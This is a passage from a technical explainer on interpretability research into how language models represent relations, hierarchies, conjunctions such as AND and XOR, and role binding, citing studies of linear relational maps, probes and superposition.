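2. Treat everything the model does between these two points as a function *F*, so that *o* = *F*(*s*).
3. Compute the Jacobian *J* of *F* at *s*. This is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each entry of *o* for a small change in each entry of *s*.
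4. For an activation *s*′ close to *s*, calculus gives *F*(*s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*) + *J*(*s*′ − *s*). This is the same as *Js*′ plus a constant vector, *F*(*s*) − *Js*.
5. Repeat this for eight musicians. Average the matrices to get *W* and the constants to get *b*.
6. For a new musician with activation *s*, compute *Ws* + *b*, apply the unembedding and take the top token.

The method assumes that one matrix will work for all musicians, although calculus only guarantees a good approximation near each example. In practice, the map got the direction of the change from one entity to another right but underestimated its size. The true change was about 2.5 times larger for athletes' sports and 4.2 times larger for capital cities. Hernandez and colleagues attributed this to layer normalisation, which discards the lengths of vectors, and corrected for it by multiplying *W* by a constant β. For GPT-J, an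 open model with six billion parameters, β = 2.25 raised the average agreement between the map and the model from 43% to 59%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the formula in a way that makes the role of β easier to see:

β*Ws* + *b* = average of *F*(*s*ᵢ) + β × average of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

The first term is the typical answer over the eight reference musicians *s*ᵢ, and the second is how far this musician differs from them. If β is too small, the typical answer dominates and the output is the same instrument for almost every musician.

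Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, and scored the map only on facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for more than 60% of the entities. Agreement was 84% to 87% on capital cities, depending on the wording of the prompt, and around 80% on sports. It was 92% to 93% on turning adjectives into superlatives and 41% to 46% on occupations.

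The map failed on company CEOs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers for more than 6% of them. The relations with the worst results mostly had the names of people or companies as answers. One possible explanation Hernandez and colleagues give is that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

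Simpler methods did worse on the relations where this method worked. One added a constant vector to *s* for each relation, as in the word-vector arithmetic where "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen". Another applied the relation's map to the entity's initial embedding instead of its middle-layer activation. The second method's weaker results suggest that the embedding of "Davis" contains little information about trumpets, and that the early layers add it when they process the name.

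To test whether the model uses the structure that the map describes, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If *o* is the activation for "trumpet" and *o*′ the one for "guitar", then adding *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to the activation for Miles Davis should change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". A full inverse doesn't work, because *W* shrinks many directions almost to nothing and inverting it amplifies the noise along them. With an inverse that keeps only the strongest directions, the edit succeeded in 81% of cases on average. The map's answers agreed with the model's only 59% of the time, so a map that often fails to reproduce the model's answers can still find the part of the activation that determines them.

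The maps can also recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues put a false statement, such as that England's capital is Oslo, in the prompt twice and had GPT-J complete it a third time. On more than 11,000 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer in 2% of cases, while the map applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example) gave it in 54%. When the prompt included an instruction to repeat the false statement exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%.

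### Why some relations fit

Hernandez and colleagues described which relations were linear but could only guess why. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a reason in the training data. They used the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training text is public, and counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same training sequence. They did this for 25 relations at eight stages of training, and measured linearity by how often the backward edit succeeded.

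The average number of times a relation's entities and answers occurred together correlated at 0.82 with the success of the edits. The correlation was lower for the count of the entity alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, the edits almost always worked in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, however early in training this happened. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the one-billion-parameter OLMo model. These are correlations over three models, and relations with rarer pairs were sometimes linear too. Merullo and colleagues could also estimate how often a term had occurred in a model's training data from how linear its relations were, even for a model whose data they had not used to fit the estimate.

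Rohweder and colleagues find that much of the variation in how well the linear maps work has to do with the entity, not the relation. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, the map for capital cities agrees with the model on 87.5% of countries, while the map for people's fathers agrees on 7.5%. They predicted these differences without using the relations. They placed each entity in the prompt "… is known for", computed the Jacobian there and checked how highly it ranked the answer the model would give when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69 in the six other models they tried, and in two of these, GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, simply applying the unembedding to the entity's activation predicted success better.

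In their interpretation, a linear map can read an attribute to the extent that it is already prominent in the entity's activation. A country brings its capital to mind, for example, while few people are known for their father. The prediction fails when there are very few or very many possible answers. First names have low prominence scores for gender, since hardly any name is known for its gender, yet the map does well because there are only two answers. For fathers, mothers and company heads, the map does even worse than the prominence of the answers would suggest, as almost every entity has a different answer and there are hundreds of possibilities.

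Rohweder and colleagues also found problems with the standard tests, and these affect the older results too. A map counts as right if it gets the first token of the answer. When the relation is the university someone attended, the model answers "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well without identifying any university. More than half of the fathers and mothers in the dataset share a first token with another answer.

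Some names also lead the model to represent a different person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. A reading that seems to have failed may therefore be a correct reading of the model's representation of someone else. This resembles the Othello case, except that the researchers were wrong about the entity rather than the concept.

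The Jacobian may also be a poor tool for finding a linear map even where one exists. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call it a crude approximation and train a probe instead. They give the model a sentence and a question, such as whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense, and record the probabilities of the possible answers. They then train the probe to reproduce those probabilities from the activation for the sentence alone. The probe found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. For tense, it matched Llama-3.1-8B closely and Gemma-2-2B much less well, and the results also changed with the layer and the wording of the question.

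The probe has to match the model's answers even when they are wrong. Llama often failed to tell subjective from objective sentences, but a linear probe could still roughly read its mistaken answers from the middle layers. We can therefore use a linear probe to predict what the model will answer without learning whether the answer is true. Later sections cover probes that aim at truth. If the model gives the same answer to every sentence, a probe that ignores the activation matches it perfectly, so Valer and colleagues add a score that detects this.

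### From relations to concept directions

Inverting a relation's map can also produce ordinary concept directions, as *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) showed. Applying the inverse of the map for "is located in" to the activation for "France" as an answer gives a direction for "located in France" among the activations of cities. One map gives a direction for every country, including countries not among the examples used to estimate it. In their tests, these directions classified entities better than ordinary trained probes and could also change the model's output.

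The inverse map produces a vector in the same space as the activations, so in the previous section's terms it is a representation vector. Chanin and colleagues also use it as a probe vector, measuring activations along it. Representation and probe vectors only have to agree in suitable coordinates, so the good results are a fact about these models and don't follow from the construction.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method to hierarchies, such as Osaka in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. They estimated a separate map for each step of the hierarchy and for each of five domains, and tested the maps on branches that they had not used. For places, for example, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also tried to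 change the parent that the model predicted by adding the direction of the new parent and subtracting that of the old one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the steps of each hierarchy, were:

| Domain | Correct parent, from the relation maps | Correct parent, from a standard linear classifier | Successful edits with the relation maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 55% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% |
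| People | 89% | 63% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% |
| Living things | 72% | 55% | 57% |

The classifier can't predict a parent it has never seen, so it had to train on part of the test data. Despite this advantage, it did worse in every domain. An edit counted as a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one. Hernandez and colleagues used a harder test, which required the new parent to become the top prediction.

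Some of the errors show that the maps extract each level separately. For the Chinese city of Leping, they gave India, which is wrong, then Eastern Asia and Asia, which are right. For "dolphin", they extracted the correct group, cetaceans, from the model's activation, but then "fish" instead of "mammal". If the maps derived each level from the one below, they would not place a city in India and then in Eastern Asia.

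Sakata and colleagues found that the maps need only about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions in an activation. The dimensions for places differ from those for people or organisations, but the hierarchies have a similar shape in each domain. So a direction for one domain is of little use in another, even though the relation ("is part of" or "is a kind of") is much the same.

### How attention heads extract attributes

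The linear maps summarise all the computation between the entity and the answer. According to Geva and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Rohweder and colleagues, the model recalls a fact in three stages. First, the MLP layers add many attributes to the activation at the last token of the entity's name. Then information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position retrieve the relevant attribute from the entity.

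The formula for an attention head explains how the last stage can work. At the end of "Miles Davis plays the", a head that puts almost all its weight on "Davis" adds approximately its matrix *M* times the activation at "Davis". If the head works in 128 dimensions and the stream has 4,096, *M* has a rank of at most 128, so the activation at "Davis" can change along 3,968 independent directions without affecting what the head adds. If his birthplace is encoded along those directions and his instrument is not, the head extracts the instrument in one linear step.

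The matrix *M* is the same for every prompt, so the relation affects the attention weights instead. The head computes its query from the activation at "the", which by then contains information about "plays". This can determine whether the head attends to "Davis", so different questions would activate different heads. Hernandez and colleagues cite the work by Geva and colleagues as evidence that particular heads specialise in particular relations, although they also describe the whole mechanism as complex and spread over many heads and layers.

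On this account, a relation is close to linear when the same heads attend to the entity with similar weights across entities and the later MLP layers change the heads' output little. A single matrix will fit badly if the weights vary a lot between entities or the later layers have to process that output further.

Wang (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found activations at the last position of the prompt that carry only the relation. Moving such an activation into a prompt about a different entity made the model recall the corresponding fact about that entity, which supports the idea that the relation and the entity's attributes come from different places.

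Rohweder and colleagues combined parts of two linear maps, adding the constant *b* from the capital-city map to the term β*Ws* from the largest-city map. They tested this mixture on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. It gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as the unmixed capital-city map, while the constant alone gave none. The entity's term thus seems to contain both cities, and the constant seems to shift the output towards one of them. The reverse mixture gave the largest city for 8 countries, against 12 for the unmixed largest-city map, and the sample of 22 countries is small.

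### Why the reverse question can fail

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues coined the term "reversal curse" for a weakness of the language models of the time. A model that had learned from its training data that A is B often could not answer a question that mentioned B and asked for A. For example, it might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as her son.

This is easy to explain if the model stores facts in its MLP layers, as the account above assumes. A neuron that recognises "Tom Cruise" and adds his mother's name does nothing when the text mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The model would need a different neuron to add her son's name, whereas a database could use a single entry for both.

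Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" strengthens only the connection from Cruise to his mother, because the model has to predict "Mary" from the words before it but never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The activation at "Cruise" can then contain information about his mother that a linear map can extract, but the activation at "Pfeiffer" contains nothing about her son for any map, linear or nonlinear, to extract.

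Some relations also have no single answer in reverse. A map from musicians to instruments sends every trumpeter to nearly the same point, so no inverse can recover which trumpeter it started from. A model's failure to go from "trumpet" to Miles Davis is therefore not necessarily an error. Relations with one answer in each direction, like a country and its capital, are a fairer test.

Hernandez and colleagues successfully inverted their maps, but this does not refute the reversal curse. Their inverse starts from the difference between two final activations and calculates how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". In this procedure, the model never reads the word "guitar" and then names a guitarist. The directions from Chanin and colleagues have the same limit. A direction for "plays the guitar" can pick out the guitarists from a set of activations for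 musicians, but only if someone supplies that set.

The frequency counts also don't show whether a model saw a fact in both orders, because Merullo and colleagues counted a pair whenever both names occurred in the same training sequence. If Pfeiffer's name always came after her son's, the pair could pass the threshold of 1,000 occurrences without the model ever having to predict his name from hers. To answer in both directions, a model needs to see the fact in both orders during training or have the sentence in its prompt, where an attention head at the end of the question can read from either name.

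## Combining concepts by adding and by conjunction

The readers described so far extract one value from an activation. Many tasks depend on a combination of values, such as whether someone has both the first name Michael and the surname Jordan. Representing two concepts as a sum requires no extra neurons and works even for combinations that never appeared in training. Computing their conjunction requires the nonlinear function *g* and, in the simplest design, one neuron for every pair of concepts.

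### What each code for coloured shapes allows

Olah took the coloured shapes in his note from Thorpe, who used them in 1989 to compare ways in which neurons might represent objects. With four colours and four shapes, the main codes differ as follows:

| Code | Units | What a weighted sum with a threshold can pick out | A "red" probe fitted without any red triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per coloured shape | 16 | Any set of coloured shapes | Misses red triangles |
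| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | Any colour, any shape, any single pair | Finds red triangles |
| One pattern of four units per coloured shape | 4 | Few sets, depending on the patterns | Usually does not exist |

The last column shows why Olah doubts whether the 16-unit code has a "red" feature. If the training examples leave out red triangles, the probe on the 8-unit code still learns a weight for the red unit, which red triangles also activate. On the 16-unit code, the probe learns separate weights for red circles, red squares and so on, but none for red triangles.

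The dense code represents 16 coloured shapes with four units by giving each its own on-off pattern. "Red" is then a set of four of the 16 patterns. There are 1,820 such sets, and a weighted sum with a threshold can separate only 88 of them from the other 12 patterns. In those 88, the four patterns form either a square face of a four-dimensional cube or one corner and three of its neighbours. Using two units for the colour and two for the shape would avoid the problem, but an arbitrary assignment almost never avoids it. The dense code also can't represent two objects at once, because their patterns merge into the pattern of a third. Nor does it have patterns for intermediate objects, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

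Olah sees composition and superposition as two ways to use the same limited set of patterns. Twenty on-off units have 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. If concepts can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so the units can represent only 20 concepts. They can represent 184 if at most three occur together, 1,447 if at most two do, and about a million if no two ever do. These figures only count patterns. Reading the concepts with linear probes takes many more dimensions, as the earlier capacity bounds show.

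A network can therefore use superposition for concepts that rarely combine and put the others in separate units. In Thorpe's fourth code, colours share one group of units because an object has only one colour, and units A and B together represent green. Shapes share a different group, in which D and E together represent square, so colours and shapes can still be combined.

### Adding vectors in practice

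In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors represent properties such as gender and plural as directions. The best-known demonstration computes "king" − "man" + "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen". Linzen noted in 2016 that the standard test excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often one of the three, because the step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distance between words. The published scores therefore overstated how much adding this step contributed. If "queen" is already the nearest remaining neighbour of "king", the test would succeed without it.

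In a transformer, the vector for a phrase depends on all of its words, so nothing guarantees that it is a sum of one part per word. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested this on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space and matches them by dot product. They approximated each phrase by

vector(colour, object) ≈ *u*₀ + *u*(colour) + *u*(object)

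The vector *u*₀ is the mean over all the phrases, and *u*(green) is the mean over the phrases with "green" minus *u*₀. Trager and colleagues call these parts "ideal words", which differ from the vectors CLIP gives to the words alone. The approximation is exact only if the difference between "a red bike" and "a blue bike" equals the difference between "a red house" and "a blue house", and likewise for every other pair. This is a strong condition, since with ten colours and 20 objects, the 200 phrase vectors would have to fit in 29 dimensions. But when it holds approximately, a classifier can compare an image with 30 ideal words instead of 200 phrases. Trager and colleagues found that sums often approximated CLIP's vectors well enough to be useful for classification and retrieval.

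They also proved that a sum is exact if and only if the colour and the object are independent given any image, assuming that the image vectors span the whole space. This is because the dot product in CLIP corresponds to the logarithm of a probability, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. A picture of a green bike in front of a red house violates this independence, because the colour depends on which object the caption mentions. "Green house" is a problem for a different reason, because it can also suggest a building for plants.

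Steering relies on the same additivity. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates Park and colleagues' 2023 condition that a steering vector raises the probability of its own attribute and leaves independent attributes unchanged. The condition must hold for every context vector, including those already steered, so adding the vectors for "French" and "female" in either order raises the probability of both. The condition does not cover attributes that depend on each other, and it applies to the final activation, while researchers often steer in the middle layers.

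In 2023, Todd and colleagues tested whether vectors for whole tasks could be added together. They extracted a "function vector" from a model as it worked through examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a new prompt made the model perform the task. Adding the vectors for different tasks together made the model perform the combined task only to some extent.

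### Hierarchies as sums

The difference "queen" minus "king" works as a gender direction because gender has two contrasting values. "Animal" has no such counterpart. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore gave each category a vector with a definite length, estimated from the unembedding vectors of its words after the change in the rule for angles described earlier. Their theory predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". We can then write

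dog = animal + (mammal − animal) + (dog − mammal)

and each step down the hierarchy adds a part that doesn't disturb the ones before. The intuition is that learning that the next word names a mammal and not a reptile should not change how likely it is to name an animal. Categories that exclude each other, such as mammals, birds and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by what is a kind of what, in Gemma and LLaMA-3. As Sakata and colleagues point out, the method only covers the unembedding and concepts that are a single token, so it can't place Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

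*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* then tested the method on emotions and on "nonsense" categories of unrelated words, neither of which should have this structure. Sadness and joy came out at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories formed simplices just as the animals did. Part of the reason is that random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The new rule for angles also pushes vectors towards right angles. An expanded version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors.

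Park and colleagues replied that the emotion plot had left out the vector for joy. When they estimated it, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from a right angle. They agreed that their first experiments had lacked baselines and added some. In one, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that a category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and its parent the same words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". These meaningless hierarchies also produced right angles, which shows that putting one set of words inside another is enough to produce them. When they split the data used to estimate the vectors, to remove the effect of this overlap, only the real hierarchies still produced right angles.

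This last comparison is the best evidence that right angles are related to meaning. The simplices have weaker support, since the reply defends them with the theory rather than a similar control. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers another explanation, which doesn't require exact right angles. Its theory predicts, from how often words appear near each other, that the main directions of variation among word vectors separate the large branches of a hierarchy first and the finer ones later. The prediction held for word2vec, an early kind of word vector, and carried over well to large language models.

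### AND, OR and XOR

Adding two concepts leaves both in the activation, but a model often needs to compute whether both are present. Let *x* and *y* each be 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. Then *x* AND *y* is 1 if both are present, *x* OR *y* is 1 if at least one is, and *x* XOR *y* is 1 if exactly one is.

| *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | AND | OR | XOR | Best linear estimate of AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
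| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

A threshold of 1.5 on *x* + *y* gives AND, and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. No weighted sum and threshold give XOR. Suppose *ax* + *by* were above a threshold *t* exactly when XOR is 1:

- (0, 0) must not exceed the threshold, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- (1, 0) and (0, 1) must exceed it, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
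- Adding these gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*, and since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* > *t*.
- But (1, 1) must not exceed it, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, which is a contradiction.

We can compute AND by thresholding a sum, but the sum itself is a poor estimate of AND's value. For any formula *c* + *ax* + *by*, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For AND, the first pair totals 1 and the second totals 0. The sizes of the formula's four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more. The formula (*x* + *y*)/2 − 1/4 is off by exactly 1/4 on every input, which is the smallest possible worst error. For XOR the two totals differ by 2, and the best formula is the constant 1/2, which ignores both inputs.

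So a probe that classifies red circles correctly does not show that the network has computed "red circle" as a concept, because the probe would also work if the network stored only red and circle. A probe that recovers the value of AND with an error well below 1/4, or one that classifies XOR correctly, is better evidence that the activation contains more than the sum of the two.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish concepts whose presence and absence a plane can separate from concepts whose value a probe can read within a small error ε. Garg and colleagues call the second property linear accessibility. The first property is weaker and isn't enough for building conjunctions. Suppose values up to 0.49 count as absent and values from 0.51 count as present. A conjunction of two concepts must then accept (0.51, 0.51) and (1,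 1) but reject (1, 0.49) and (0.49, 1). The midpoint of the two rejected points, (0.745, 0.745), lies between the two accepted points, so no plane can separate the accepted points from the rejected ones. Hänni and colleagues prove that when concepts have arbitrarily small margins, even adding an MLP layer may not make their conjunction separable.

Superposition adds interference to the inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers reading every pairwise conjunction of *m* stored concepts by probing with the sum of the two concepts' vectors. The result is about 2 if both concepts are present and 1 if only one is, so the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. With *k* active concepts in *d* dimensions, the interference in a probe of length 1 is on the order of √(*k*/*d*), or about 0.05 for ten active concepts in 4,000 dimensions. This is small, but a million concepts have about 500 billion pairs,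 so rare large errors matter. The required number of dimensions depends on whether the average number of wrong outputs must approach zero or whether it is enough for all outputs to be right on nearly every text. The first requirement is stricter because a rare text on which many outputs fail together can keep the average high.

### Conjunction as a region

A weighted sum with a threshold divides the space of activations into two halves. Activations that satisfy two concepts at once lie where two such halves overlap, which is a wedge. Xiong builds a theory of concepts on this, in which "bird" is the overlap of the halves for "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly". Adding conditions such as "can hunt" shrinks the region to birds of prey. In this theory, a narrower category has more conditions, and the conjunction of two categories has the conditions of both.

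Xiong tested this on five areas of WordNet. GPT-4o listed attributes and labeled which words have them, and Xiong then fitted one direction and threshold per attribute. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83% for animals and 71% for events in Gemma-7B, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. Xiong also used the attributes to predict which categories contain which others, and reached 77% for animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

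The evidence for conjunction is weaker. The conjunction of "horse" and "zebra" ranks "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare" highest, although hardly any animal is both. The score takes the smaller of the two categories' values for each attribute, which favours attributes they share, whereas Xiong's definition requires a conjunction to have the attributes of both. The results are better evidence that the model represents individual attributes linearly than that it represents their conjunctions.

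### Neurons that compute conjunctions

An MLP neuron can compute AND exactly. If *g* replaces negative numbers with zero, *g*(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise.

This would let a model look up an athlete's sport. Suppose the activation at "Jordan" contains "surname Jordan" from the embedding and "first name Michael", which an attention head copied from the previous word. A neuron that sums these two features with a bias of −1 is active only for Michael Jordan, and its output vector can add "plays basketball" to the residual stream. A later linear probe can then read the sport, as Hernandez and colleagues' maps do.

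Adding a score for the first name to a score for the last name wouldn't work in general. Suppose the totals for Michael Jordan and Magic Johnson are above the threshold for basketball, and the total for the sprinter Michael Johnson is below it. The total for "Magic Jordan" equals Michael Jordan's plus Magic Johnson's minus Michael Johnson's, so it must also be above the threshold. If a golfer had that name, no choice of scores would be right for all four people. A neuron that detects one full name avoids this problem, but a model would need a separate neuron for every athlete.

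### Many conjunctions from few neurons

One neuron per pair quickly becomes too expensive, since 1,000 concepts have 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can share neurons between pairs if only a few concepts are active at a time. Each neuron reads a random subset of the concepts and is active if at least two of them are present. To read one pair, such as "red" and "circle", a probe averages the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 100 of these, and any other concept, such as "French", also feeds 5 of them. The average then depends on the text:

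- Red and circle are both present: all 100 neurons output 1, and the average is 1.
- Only red is present: every neuron outputs 0.
- Red and French are present, but not circle: 5 neurons output 1, and the average is 0.05.
- All three are present: 95 neurons output 1 and 5 output 2, so the average is 1.05.

Each neuron responds to many unrelated pairs, but the averages are close to the right values. This is called computation in superposition because the outputs as well as the inputs outnumber the neurons.

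Hänni and colleagues state in their abstract that about *m*^(2/3) neurons are enough to compute all pairwise ANDs of *m* concepts, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Their theorem for a single layer needs fewer, about √*m*. They need *m*^(2/3) for deep networks that compute many such steps in sequence, because small reading errors could otherwise grow exponentially with depth and they add a layer after each step to reduce them. For a million concepts, which form about 500 billion pairs, *m*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*m* is 1,000.

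These figures leave out factors that grow with the logarithm of *m*, which are enormous for real models. As Shi and colleagues state the result, the number of neurons grows only with (log *m*)⁸ when every concept has its own input. With natural logarithms, (log *m*)⁸ is more than a billion for a million concepts. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons grows, but does not show that a layer of realistic size could do this. It also assumes yes-or-no concepts, few of them active at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether most concepts in real models are like that.

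So few neurons can produce so many outputs because the task is always the same. The layer computes every pair, and whatever reads the layer's output later selects among them. A network that must be able to compute any particular list of conjunctions has to store the list in its weights. According to a lower bound by Adler and Shavit, which Shi and colleagues report, this takes at least on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ bits for *m*′ outputs. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network with *d*-dimensional activations can store and compute with only about *d*² concepts, far fewer than the number in the theorems about storage alone, which grows exponentially with *d*.

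Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights lets a linear probe read the AND of any pair of concepts. The probe gives a positive weight to neurons that both concepts push in the same direction and a negative weight to neurons that they push in opposite directions. A linear probe can therefore find a conjunction that the network never learned to compute and no later layer uses.

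### XORs that the model has no reason to compute

In 2024, Marks observed that linear probes can read XORs of unrelated concepts from language models. He took statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", with and without "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of them. A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" was true. The model has no obvious use for this XOR. By the proof above, no linear probe could read it if the activation contained only a sum of the two concepts.

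Since XOR equals *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, and *xy* is AND, XOR is linearly readable whenever *x*, *y* and their AND are. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the many conjunctions in an activation are by-products of the kind their theorem about random weights predicts. However, Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Both concepts were still readable, but the XOR probe's accuracy was no higher than 75%, which a probe can reach by treating XOR as OR and being wrong only when both concepts are present. Random weights alone therefore do not explain the result in this model.

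Marks thought the most likely explanation was that a trained model computes many useful features that correlate slightly with such conjunctions, and that a probe can add up these weak signals. Another possibility is that concepts share neurons and attention heads, so the vector for "Alice" is slightly different when "not" is present. If that difference is systematic, it is itself a direction for the conjunction. Under either explanation, XOR directions should usually be weaker than the directions for the basic concepts.

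The strength of these directions affects whether probes work on new kinds of text. Suppose *x* and *y* are each +1 or −1, and the activation contains *x* along one direction and the product *xy*, which carries the same information as XOR, along another with strength σ. If *y* is always +1 in the training data, the two directions always agree, and a typical probe for *x* uses both, with weights 1 and σ. Its reading is (1 + σ²)*x*. On texts where *y* is −1, the product changes sign, and the reading is (1 − σ²)*x*. If σ is 1, the reading is zero and the probe is useless on these texts. If σ is 0.5, the reading falls from 1.25*x* to 0.75*x*, so the probe is still right, but by a smaller margin. In Marks's experiments, a probe for whether a statement is true carried over well from statements beginning with "Alice" to those beginning with "Bob", but less well from statements without "not" to those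 with it.

Penalising large weights during training may also help probes learn the basic concept rather than a combination such as XOR. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a small network trained on the all-pairs AND task. The weights that read *x* from its four groups of neurons are 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, and the weights that read XOR are 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. The XOR weights are about 2.4 times as long, so a penalty on squared length is nearly six times as large. A regularised probe will therefore tend to learn *x* when both fit the training data equally well.

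## Recording which property belongs to which thing

Probes for "red" and neurons for "red AND circle" work well on a text about one thing. When a text mentions two things, a sum of concepts has the same weakness as Olah's eight-unit code for coloured shapes. The sum is identical for "a red circle and a blue square" and "a red square and a blue circle", so no function of it, linear or nonlinear, could tell the two texts apart. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would also get the same vector, as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

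In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing such relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the many mechanisms that researchers have since proposed in reply. The simplest gives each combination its own vector, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". But the network would need a vector for every word in every position, and learning "scientist as object" would not help it learn "scientist as subject". Most other proposals build the combination from reusable parts.

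### Multiplying instead of adding

Smolensky's 1990 tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers (here, words), each paired with a role (here, subject or object). Each filler and role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

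Let dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and ignore the verb. "Dog as subject" is then the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and "man as object" is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The two sentences come out as follows:

| Sentence | Plain sum of the words | Sum of the two matrices | Matrix times (1, 0) | Matrix times (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), dog | (0, 1), man |
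| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), man | (1, 0), dog |

Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector recovers the subject, and multiplying it by the object vector recovers the object. This step, called unbinding, works with the role vectors only because they are at right angles. If the object vector were (0.6, 0.8), like "happy" in the earlier example, the matrix for "dog bites man" would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), which is the dog vector plus 0.6 times the man vector. Multiplying it by the earlier cat probe, (1, −0.75), would give (1, 0), the dog vector alone. A role therefore needs a probe vector as well as a representation vector. Exact unbinding is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

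An activation is a list of *d* numbers, not a matrix, so McCoy and colleagues write the matrix out as one long list, multiply it by a learned matrix *W* and add a constant vector *b*. For any fixed role, all of this is linear in the filler, so we can rewrite the formula with one matrix per role:

activation = *A*ₛ · dog + *A*ₒ · man + *b*

Wattenberg and Viégas call this additive matrix binding and note that attention layers do something similar, since each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix. Apart from the constant, the activation is still a sum of representation vectors, as linear representation requires. Under this formula, the vectors for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" must also both come from a single vector for "dog".

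### Fitting the formula to trained models

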